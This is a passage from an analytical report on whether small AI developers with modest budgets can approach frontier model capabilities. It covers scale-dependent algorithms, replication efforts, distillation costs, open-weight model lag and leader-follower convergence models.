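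*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this idea by training networks of different sizes on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and on five filtered versions of that sample. The smallest network, with 15 million parameters, never did as well on the raw sample as on most of the filtered versions. Networks with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw sample after enough passes through it. Large networks even learned from pages with shuffled words, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

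Filtering stops helping when a developer has so much compute that good text runs out. Mohri and colleagues predict that the complete archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat a commonly used filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. Even the largest developers are far below that point, so they still benefit from filtering, but they can't be as selective as small ones. DCLM-Baseline, one of the most heavily filtered public collections, keeps about 1% of the archive, or 3.8 trillion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a $10,000 run needs 0.2 trillion tokens and a $1 million run needs 2.2 trillion, so both could train on this collection without repeating text. A $10 million run needs 7 trillion and would go through it about twice, which lowers quality only slightly. According to Patel and Han, frontier developers use up to 100 times more text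 than the rule recommends because it lets them get good results from smaller models, which are cheaper to run.

There is also some evidence that the gain from better text persists in runs larger than Patel and Han's, which cost about $7 each. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of text collections at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, close to what the $10,000 budget would buy. The reported gain for DCLM-Baseline was tenfold, although most of the common collections were within a factor of three of each other.

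### How far can the lines be extended?

Gundlach and colleagues' largest figures come from extrapolating far beyond their experiments. They trained Transformers with up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷, then projected the results to as much as 10²³. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic. The revised paper shows that if the difference between the two architectures' scaling exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain by 2023 would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times instead of 3,360.

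The LSTM's slope is also uncertain, for the reason illustrated by Qiu and colleagues' work. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and never made the same effort with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But even the lowest figure in their test is more than 60 times the gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows is much stronger than the evidence for the exact size of that advantage.

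It is less clear that scale dependence explains recent progress. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data drove the gains instead. The 2026 Claude models fit that pattern, since most used less compute than Grok 4 did in 2025.

None of these studies covers post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, because it can only strengthen what a model already gets right some of the time, and weak models rarely succeed at difficult tasks. Ho suspects that training GPT-2 to reason step by step would have been a waste of time. But nobody has measured how the gain from post-training changes with compute.

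A small developer may already be able to afford enough compute for such training to start working. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasons step by step, and training it took about as much compute as training GPT-3, an amount that would cost a little over $200,000 at the 2025 rate. This shows that a model trained with that much compute can reason, but not that a small developer could train one alone, because OpenAI may have used stronger models to help.

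The most recent objection is that scale dependence hardly distorts the rates that companies measure. Davidson (2026) makes it in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, which considers whether AI systems that do research could improve AI very rapidly without more chips. He expects companies to compare each new model with the previous year's methods, not with LSTMs. In his example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company measures an efficiency gain of about three. If it had used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5×10²⁵ to match the result, so the gain with compute held constant is 2.5, only a little lower.

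Davidson stresses that he made up these numbers, and he is guessing how companies measure progress. If he is right about the method, the annual rates companies report contain little of the illusory progress that comes from comparing against an obsolete method. But his two runs differ in size by only a factor of three. A small developer's run is between 33 and 33,000 times smaller than Grok 4's, and a gain that changes slowly with size can change a lot over that range. His argument makes the rate at the frontier more believable, but it doesn't show that small developers get the same rate.

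### What each budget gets

The table shows roughly how much a small developer would lose. It applies Gundlach and colleagues' revised fit and Tian and colleagues' formula to each budget at the 2025 rate, and to a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Run | Transformer compared with LSTM | Mixture of experts compared with dense model |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3,800× | 7.5× |
| $1 million | 23,000× | 12× |
| $10 million | 56,000× | 15× |
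| 10²⁷ FLOP (about $670 million) | 280,000× | 23× |

All these figures extrapolate beyond the runs that the researchers used to fit their lines, and only the $10,000 figure for mixtures of experts is close to a size tested in these studies. Still, each budget gets about the same share of the gain in both columns. On a logarithmic scale, a $10 million run gets about 87% of the largest run's gain, a $1 million run about 80% and a $10,000 run about 65%.

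If every future improvement followed this pattern, the time a small developer needs to match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would grow as follows.

| Budget | Wait if frontier efficiency improves 3× a year | Wait if it improves 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4.4 years instead of 3.8 | 2.1 years instead of 1.8 |
| $1 million | 7.4 years instead of 5.9 | 3.6 years instead of 2.8 |
| $10,000 | 16 years instead of 10 | 7.4 years instead of 4.8 |

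For a start-up with $10 million, the delay is a few months, far less than the uncertainty about the annual rate. An academic group with $1 million would wait about 25% longer, and the student more than 50% longer.

These delays are probably too long if progress continues as it has in the past few years. The other two studies of mixtures of experts found gentler slopes, and better text accounts for about two thirds of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment, on a logarithmic scale. Text improvements don't seem to need a large run, and a small developer can be more selective about which text it uses. The delays would be too short if the next major advance had a slope as steep as the Transformer's and gave no benefit below a size that only large companies can afford. None of the advances studied here has a threshold that high. The Transformer was already ahead in runs that cost a fraction of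 a cent, and mixtures of experts were several times as efficient in runs that cost a few thousand dollars.

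## How close have small teams come to frontier results?

Small teams have been copying the results of large AI companies for years, so we can compare these projected waits with real ones. But almost all of these teams relied on published methods, donated computers or models that somebody else had already trained. When a copy was fast and cheap, somebody else had often paid for the expensive part of the work.

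### Volunteers and academics, 2018 to 2022

In December 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks some way ahead. Training brings the network's first guesses closer to what the search finds. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's chips to play 44 million games in nine hours. No volunteer project had that much hardware, but each game is independent, so thousands of home computers can play separately and upload only the finished games.

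Gary Linscott, a programmer who had worked on the chess program Stockfish, started Leela Chess Zero on this plan in early 2018. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final of a leading computer chess championship, about a year and a half after DeepMind's announcement. Its volunteers eventually played more than a billion games, far more than AlphaZero needed.

Language models were harder to copy. GPT-3, from May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online that summer, set out to build a free equivalent. Google lent them chips for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that did about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. The cloud company CoreWeave lent them chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters released in February 2022. EleutherAI never released a model as large as the full GPT-3.

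BLOOM did reach that size in July 2022. More than a thousand researchers took part. They trained it on 384 data-centre chips in a French public supercomputer for about three and a half months, under a grant worth roughly €3 million. It generally did worse than GPT-3 in English, partly because its training text covered 46 languages.

Efforts to copy AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, went better. DeepMind demonstrated it in November 2020 but didn't publish the details until the following July. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that before then, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, from limited public information. The team, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, called its program RoseTTAFold. DeepMind then released its method and trained weights, but not the training code. OpenFold, an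 academic project led from Columbia University, wrote that code and in June 2022 released its own trained version, which was as accurate as the original.

Training AlphaFold 2 took only 128 processor cores running for about 11 days, which would have cost tens of thousands of dollars to rent. The training data came from a public database that biologists had been filling for decades. The academics could afford that much computing and had access to the data, but they had first needed DeepMind's know-how.

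### GPT-2 for $73

The biggest fall in training cost is for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who puts the cost of the original training run at about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy's free training program, nanochat, used eight H100 GPUs for three hours to train a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. That cost about $73, a 600-fold reduction. The nanochat run took 4.3×10¹⁹ FLOP, according to the program's documentation.

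Cheaper computing explains much of this. METR (2026) cites two analyses of progress since GPT-2 that both found the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of 27 to 41. If the rate also holds for Karpathy's run, the remaining factor of 15 to 22 came from cheaper computing.

Hobbyists and researchers achieve such savings in a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun. Entrants race to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Wang (2026) reported a new record of 77.34 seconds in June. At $3.99 per chip-hour, that run costs about 70 cents.

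The 45-minute starting point was a modern reproduction, so the contest's 35-fold speed-up comes on top of earlier gains. For the total improvement since OpenAI's run, METR cites one estimate of a 707-fold speed-up on the same hardware and another of a roughly 75-fold reduction in cost.

METR also classified the records up to March by where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas that contributors had adapted made it another 3 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest made it another 1.6 times faster. The contestants succeeded mostly by combining public knowledge well. Their target was also a small model that had been obsolete for years.

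### Cheap reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a similar model, and described how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. Four days later Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley announced TinyZero, a project that reproduced part of the effect of this training for less than $30.

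TinyZero applied R1's training method to a free model from Alibaba with 3 billion parameters. The model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training program rewarded only correct answers, and the model began to check and revise its attempts. This confirmed that the method works at a very small scale. The model could play Countdown, but it had nothing like R1's general ability.

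A week later, a team led from Stanford University released a more ambitious model, s1. The researchers chose 1,000 difficult questions, collected worked answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $28 at $3.99 per chip-hour. The team also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it began to finish too early.

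On a 2024 mathematics contest for American school students, s1 scored 57% and o1-preview 45%. The contest has only 30 questions, so s1's lead was about four questions. On graduate-level science questions, s1 scored 60% and o1-preview 73%. Alibaba's model had already scored 27% in mathematics and 49% in science before the $28 of training, and the Gemini model that supplied the training answers scored 60% in mathematics, slightly above s1.

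The Tiny Recursive Model relied less on other people's models. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published it in October 2025. It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test that requires inferring a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. The network has only 7 million parameters, but it runs repeatedly on its own draft answer, improving it each time. Training took about three days on four H100s and cost about $1,100.

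The tiny model scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the harder second version, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37% and 5%, but Grok 4 was already well ahead of both. The tiny model can only solve the kinds of puzzles it trained on, and its training included the worked examples from the test puzzles, in many recoloured and rotated versions. GPT-5.5 has since scored 85% on the second version, according to commenters on *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis posted on LessWrong.

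### What distillation saves, and who pays

The method behind s1 is distillation. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from it the student, and the process usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects questions in the subjects the student should learn.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer discards bad answers, for instance by checking the final result of a calculation.
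4. The student, which has normally been through pretraining already, trains to predict the remaining answers token by token.

In the strict form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. At each position in the text, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the teacher gives to token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over every possible token. The student learns which other tokens would have been nearly as good, so it gets more information from each example. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal all these probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the text alone.

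Distillation takes little compute because the student model can learn from the teacher model's successful attempts. A model that learns a hard problem by reinforcement may need hundreds of attempts before one succeeds. The results below are for several of Alibaba's Qwen models into which DeepSeek distilled R1. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
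|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires about 4 billion tokens of text. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on that text takes about 8×10²⁰ FLOP, which costs roughly $500 at the 2025 rate. But training R1 had already taken about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, and pretraining the student on Alibaba's 18 trillion tokens had taken about 3.5×10²⁴. Distillation therefore accounted for about one ten-thousandth of the computation behind the finished student. Others had already paid for the rest, which would cost about $5 million at the same rate.

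The savings also look larger on a narrow test than across a model's full range of abilities. Epoch AI finds that distilling R1 reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and of hundreds or more on MATH. For broad ability, it guesses a several-fold saving, probably less than tenfold, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills. In the table, the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but loses most of the teacher's lead over random guessing on GPQA, where guessing scores about 25%.

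Distillation also depends on access to the teacher model, and owners have started to object. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

### Training over the internet

Leela's volunteers could work separately because their computers didn't need to communicate during a game of chess. Pretraining a language model is much harder to spread across separate computers. Each chip works on different text, and after every step all the chips exchange corrections to every parameter. For 10 billion parameters at four bytes each, the corrections total 40 gigabytes per step, which would take nearly an hour to send over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

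The start-up Prime Intellect got around this with INTELLECT-1, a model of that size released in November 2024. The company used a method published by DeepMind, in which each site trains alone for 100 steps before the sites combine their changes. It also rounded each change from four bytes to one. Together these steps cut traffic between sites by a factor of 400, enough to train across data centres on three continents. The model trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6×10²² FLOP and costs $40,000 at the 2025 rate. Its test scores were no better than those of the small Llama 2 models that Meta had released 16 months earlier.

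For INTELLECT-2, in May 2025, the company instead used scattered machines for reinforcement learning. This suits slow connections better because the machines mostly send back finished attempts, much as Leela's volunteers send back games. The company started from an Alibaba reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and raised its mathematics and programming scores by about two points at most.

Prime Intellect's best-known model, INTELLECT-3, was trained in one cluster rather than over the internet. The model, from November 2025, used 512 Nvidia H200 chips, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Training took about two months, which would cost $3 million at $3.99 per chip-hour. Prime Intellect reports that the 106-billion-parameter model led others of its size, but it builds on GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai pretrained. Prime Intellect has shown that training over the internet works, but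 this report's sources include no case of anyone using it to get near the frontier.

### Is DeepSeek a small developer?

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, came out in December 2024. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. Josephson points out that Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100s for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek estimated that its run cost $5.6 million, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is within a small developer's budget, but the $11.1 million it would cost at $3.99 per GPU-hour is slightly over.

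The run also produced a model at or near the frontier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives V3 a combined score of 94.1 on the standard tests of its time, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was seven months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) uses another index and matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which makes the delay nearly ten months.

But if the final run accounted for 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's spending on research computing, as it did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the total would have been $24 million to $56 million. DeepSeek also belonged to a hedge fund that had already built a cluster of 10,000 data-centre chips. A start-up with $10 million could have paid for the final run, but not for the research DeepSeek needed to design it.

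Epoch AI estimates that a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from January 2026, took 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would cost about $4 million at the 2025 rate or $19 million at the more cautious one. It scores 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, about the same as Grok 4, which was six months older and took 86 times as much compute. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scores 150 and took an estimated 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

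This is the best evidence that a final run within reach of a small budget can produce something close to a recent frontier model. It isn't evidence that a small organisation can do it. Moonshot had raised more than $1 billion, and it is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. By July 2026 it was releasing Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than the original GPT-4 is thought to have, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

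### Twelve attempts compared

The table puts these cases together. "Weights" means that the team started from a model somebody else had trained.

| Original | Later version | How close | Delay | Compute or cost | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero | Matched | 18 months | Volunteers' computers | Method, computers |
| GPT-3 | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B | Well short | 12 and 20 months | Under 10²³ FLOP each | Method, computers |
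| GPT-3 | BLOOM | Same size, weaker in English | 25 months | About €3 million | Method, supercomputer |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | Close | 7 months | University computers | Outline of method, public data |
| AlphaFold 2 | OpenFold | Matched | 19 months, or 11 from publication | Tens of thousands of chip-hours | Method, public data |
| GPT-2 | nanochat | Matched | 7 years | $73 | Methods, public text |
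| DeepSeek-R1 | TinyZero | One number game | 4 days | Under $30 | Method, weights |
| o1-preview | s1 | Ahead in mathematics, behind in science | 5 months | About $28 | Weights, Gemini's answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tiny Recursive Model | Ahead on ARC-AGI only | 4 months | About $1,100 | Earlier recursive method |
| Llama 2 (small versions) | INTELLECT-1 | No better | 16 months | $40,000 | Method, pooled computers |
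| GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Ahead in mathematics and programming | 4 months | About $3 million | Weights |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Matched or nearly | 7 months | $5.6 million, final run only | Published methods |

Apart from DeepSeek, no team here matched a leading general-purpose model within a year. The quick successes of 2025 were in mathematics or puzzles, and most of them started from weights that had cost a large company millions of dollars. The other teams that did their own training fully matched only narrow systems, such as AlphaFold 2, or a seven-year-old language model. No small team was the first to reach a new level of general ability. The Tiny Recursive Model came closest to a first of any kind because it did so well with so few parameters.

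These are also the attempts that people remember, so the table can't give a success rate. METR makes the same point about the speedrun, where the public record contains only ideas that worked. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a rare count of the attempts behind a success. The company had coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic work on a version of the contest scored by the number of training steps. Over two weeks, the agents made about 10,000 runs, used some 14,000 chip-hours, and reached 2,930 steps, compared with the best human result of 2,990.

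Some claims of success also turn out to be wrong. In September 2024 the head of a small start-up announced Reflection 70B, a modified Llama model, as the best free model in the world, but independent testers couldn't reproduce its scores. That failure became public because the claim was so bold, whereas university groups usually don't publish disappointing models.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

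Small teams often start from weights that someone else trained, so how close they come to the frontier depends on how good open-weight models are, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The usual measure of these models' lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

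Other broad measures give slightly longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average of four months for January to May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds 4.4 months when comparing the length of tasks that models can complete.

The delay is about twice as long on private tests, whose questions are kept secret. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 tests and finds a delay of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the figure for private tests is probably closer to the truth. It may be somewhat too high, because testers often keep the questions secret by running open models through outside providers, some of which run them badly. The US government's CAISI, which tests AI models, also found a delay of about eight months for DeepSeek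 V4 Pro in April 2026. On cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the delay at six to seven months in October.

All these delays are measured from a closed model's release, but the company that developed it has it earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open models therefore trail the best existing model by longer than any of these figures.

People disagree about whether the delay before open models match leading closed ones is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues argue that it halves with each new kind of model. GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed ahead of open models for about 16 months, from March 2023 to July 2024. An open model matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents, after 4.8 months. A chart by yaroslavvb also shows the delay falling, from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between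 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models* finds instead that the delay was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since.

Much of this depends on the starting date. The trend falls if it starts in December 2024 but rises if it starts a month later, with the release of R1. The halving rests on three cases, and the last takes 6 months instead of 4.8 if counted from GPT-5.2. Leading companies have also sped up their releases. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model every 213 days in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Measured in releases, the gap has not narrowed, as open models were about 2.4 behind in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third.

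The most recent measurements lean towards a smaller delay. The British government's AI Security Institute found that open models trailed by four to seven months on cybersecurity in mid-2026, down from six to ten for earlier models. On one index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. But Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind on the same index in July 2024, so one good release doesn't establish a trend. The evidence best fits a delay that has varied between about two and ten months since 2024, with some narrowing during 2026.

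Independent groups that do their own pretraining are further behind the frontier. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, which come with the data and code needed to repeat the training. Most fully open models come from non-profits and research groups, such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI. A Swiss public consortium released one of the largest, Apertus, in September 2025. Training its 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6×10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $4 million at the 2025 rate. On general language tests, it did about as well as a Llama model of the same size from 14 months earlier, which was not the best model at the time.

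Small teams that want to be only a few months behind therefore rely on a handful of companies that release their models' weights. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included full instructions for recreating its training data, so a small team can build on these models but can't train its own on the same data. The companies could also stop releasing weights. Epoch AI notes that Meta, which argued for open models in 2024, has since moved towards closed ones, and that Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same.

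## Do the largest developers stay ahead as efficiency improves?

A more efficient method helps large developers as well as small ones. Whether small developers catch up depends on how the largest ones use the same improvement and on whether both get it at the same time.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer gets a more capable model for the same money. For example, cheaper chips and better algorithms cut the cost of training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. By then almost anyone could afford to train such a program, while a laboratory that still had $1,000 could train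 a better one.

Pilz and colleagues consider when three kinds of developer could train a model with a new ability, "Capability X". At first nobody can. As efficiency improves, the developer with the largest budget gets there first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. They stay in this order because every improvement helps all three at once. By the time the individual can train a model with Capability X, the largest developer has moved on to abilities that the other two can't afford.

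Being first matters most when an ability appears abruptly. Language models have gone from failing at three-digit addition to managing it with only a small increase in compute. If a jump like that makes a product useful for the first time, the leader may have the market to itself until efficiency improves again. Narrow systems can be an exception, because some need so little compute that budgets hardly matter. For example, DeepMind's first protein-folding program took about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3.

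The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has equally good methods, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Most of the small teams that came close to frontier results broke the last assumption by starting from another developer's weights. The other two assumptions favour small developers, because the largest companies have raised their budgets and kept many of their methods secret.

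### A leader with a thousand times the budget

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run and a follower spends $1 million, using the same methods. Suppose also that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so that every tenfold increase adds ten points:

capability = 10 × log₁₀(effective compute) + constant

The leader is then 10 × log₁₀(1,000) = 30 points ahead. Better algorithms multiply both developers' effective compute by the same number, so the gap stays at 30 points however fast efficiency improves. Faster progress does shorten the follower's delay, which is log(1,000) ÷ log(annual gain) years. The delay is ten years if efficiency doubles every year, 6.3 years if it triples and three years if it improves tenfold.

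Now suppose that capability levels off, as a test score does near full marks:

score = 100 × E ÷ (E + K)

E is effective compute, and K is the amount needed for a score of 50%. The table compares the two cases when efficiency improves tenfold a year. The starting points are arbitrary.

| Year | Leader, no ceiling | Follower, no ceiling | Gap | Leader, with ceiling | Follower, with ceiling | Gap |
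|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 91 | 1 | 90 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 99 | 9 | 90 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 100 | 91 | 9 |
| 6 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 99 | 1 |

The follower is three years behind in both cases. With a ceiling, though, it trails by 90 points in year 3 but only one point in year 6. The gap also grows before it shrinks, so a widening gap today doesn't mean that small developers will never catch up.

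If the leader keeps raising its budget, the delay grows. Suppose the leader's budget grows 3.57-fold every year, a rate some researchers have estimated for the largest developers, while the follower's stays the same. After five years, the ratio of their budgets rises from 1,000 to about 580,000. Without a ceiling, the gap is then 58 points and the follower is 5.8 years behind.

On some tasks, there is a point beyond which better performance adds little. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a voice assistant that needs to recognise only 20 commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. But in direct competition, a tiny advantage can matter a great deal. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where the slightly faster program takes the profit, and lawsuits, where the aim is to beat the other side's argument. A leading developer can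 also stay dominant after losing its technical advantage if customers already depend on its products. Its extra chips still let it run more copies of an equally good model.

### Do cheap models converge on the best?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the ceiling is the normal case. They compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from better algorithms, worth a factor of 2.8 a year, and from cheaper chips, worth 1.4. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The formula for the difference in pretraining loss is:

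gap = A × (3.9ᵗ × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14ᵗ × C₀)^(−α)

C₀ is the effective compute that both start with, t is the time in years, and A and α come from earlier research on how loss falls with compute. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap between them must eventually close.

With the paper's figures (A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and C₀ = 10²⁰ FLOP), the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at roughly five years. An older estimate of α, 0.057, moves the peak to about ten years.

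By year ten, the leader's run costs $336 million, in the range of recent frontier runs. By year twenty it would cost more than $100 trillion, about the world's annual economic output. That budget is unrealistic, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because the gap in year twenty would be about the same if the leader stopped raising its budget after year ten.

But even though the gap in loss is small by year ten, the meek developer would need another 9.3 years to reach the leader's current loss. Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from further training, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and AI-written training data may break the pattern, since a model trained on them can go beyond imitating human text. Their evidence from real models was mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the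 best had come much closer to the overall leader. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

In a follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the answer depends on how one measures capability. If a measure has an upper limit, the scores of developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates always converge. If it has no limit, their scores converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute, and hardly any measure grows that slowly. The ten-points-per-tenfold scale in the example above grows much faster, so on that scale a leader that keeps raising its budget pulls further ahead indefinitely.

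Both results can hold for the same pair of models. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. With α at 0.155, a thousand times more compute cuts the error rate per step by a factor of 2.9. The second row of the table shows the same developers after better algorithms have cut both error rates tenfold, which would take about six and a half years if algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold each year.

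| Follower's error per step | Leader's error per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.34% | 90% against 97% | 69 steps against 202 |
| 0.1% | 0.034% | 99.0% against 99.7% | 693 steps against 2,023 |

A customer with ten-step tasks would soon have no reason to pay for the leader's model, but the leader would still be 2.9 times ahead for a customer who wants to hand over the longest possible project. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about chess. More compute still produces stronger chess programs, but a cheap smartphone already beats the world champion, so the extra strength no longer matters to anyone playing against people.

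AGI, as defined here, is a fixed level of ability, so a small developer can reach it without catching up with the leader. It only needs to wait until its own effective compute is sufficient. The remaining gap would still affect how much its AGI is worth, since competitors would by then have something better.

### What 809 models show

The largest statistical test of these ideas is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted this equation:

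log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The "period" term measures progress that all developers shared, and the "developer" term measures how much better one company's models do than other models of the same date and compute. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

Between the first and last periods, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year. Over the same time, the compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers estimate that compute explains 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models. Its growth alone would have been enough to raise the top score from 30% to 85%.

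The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. It relies on a website's estimate that training GPT-4.5 took about 4×10²⁷ FLOP. Even with the largest cluster and longest run that Epoch AI assumed for the model, training at 35% utilisation could have used only about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which would make the growth about 600-fold. In the fitted equation, 600-fold growth still contributes three times as much as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute remained the main factor when they removed every estimate from that website.

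The opposite is true for modest capabilities. The least compute that a major developer used to score 15% on the test, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. This drop is the access effect, and it far exceeded the 7.5-fold shared progress because each developer could add its own tricks.

These figures should be treated as overestimates too. The search picks the single most efficient model at each date, which favours outliers, and compute efficiency varied 41-fold between the better and worse models of the same company. The 50-fold case ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left, using the larger model as a teacher. The compute figure appears to cover only this retraining, not the training of the larger model.

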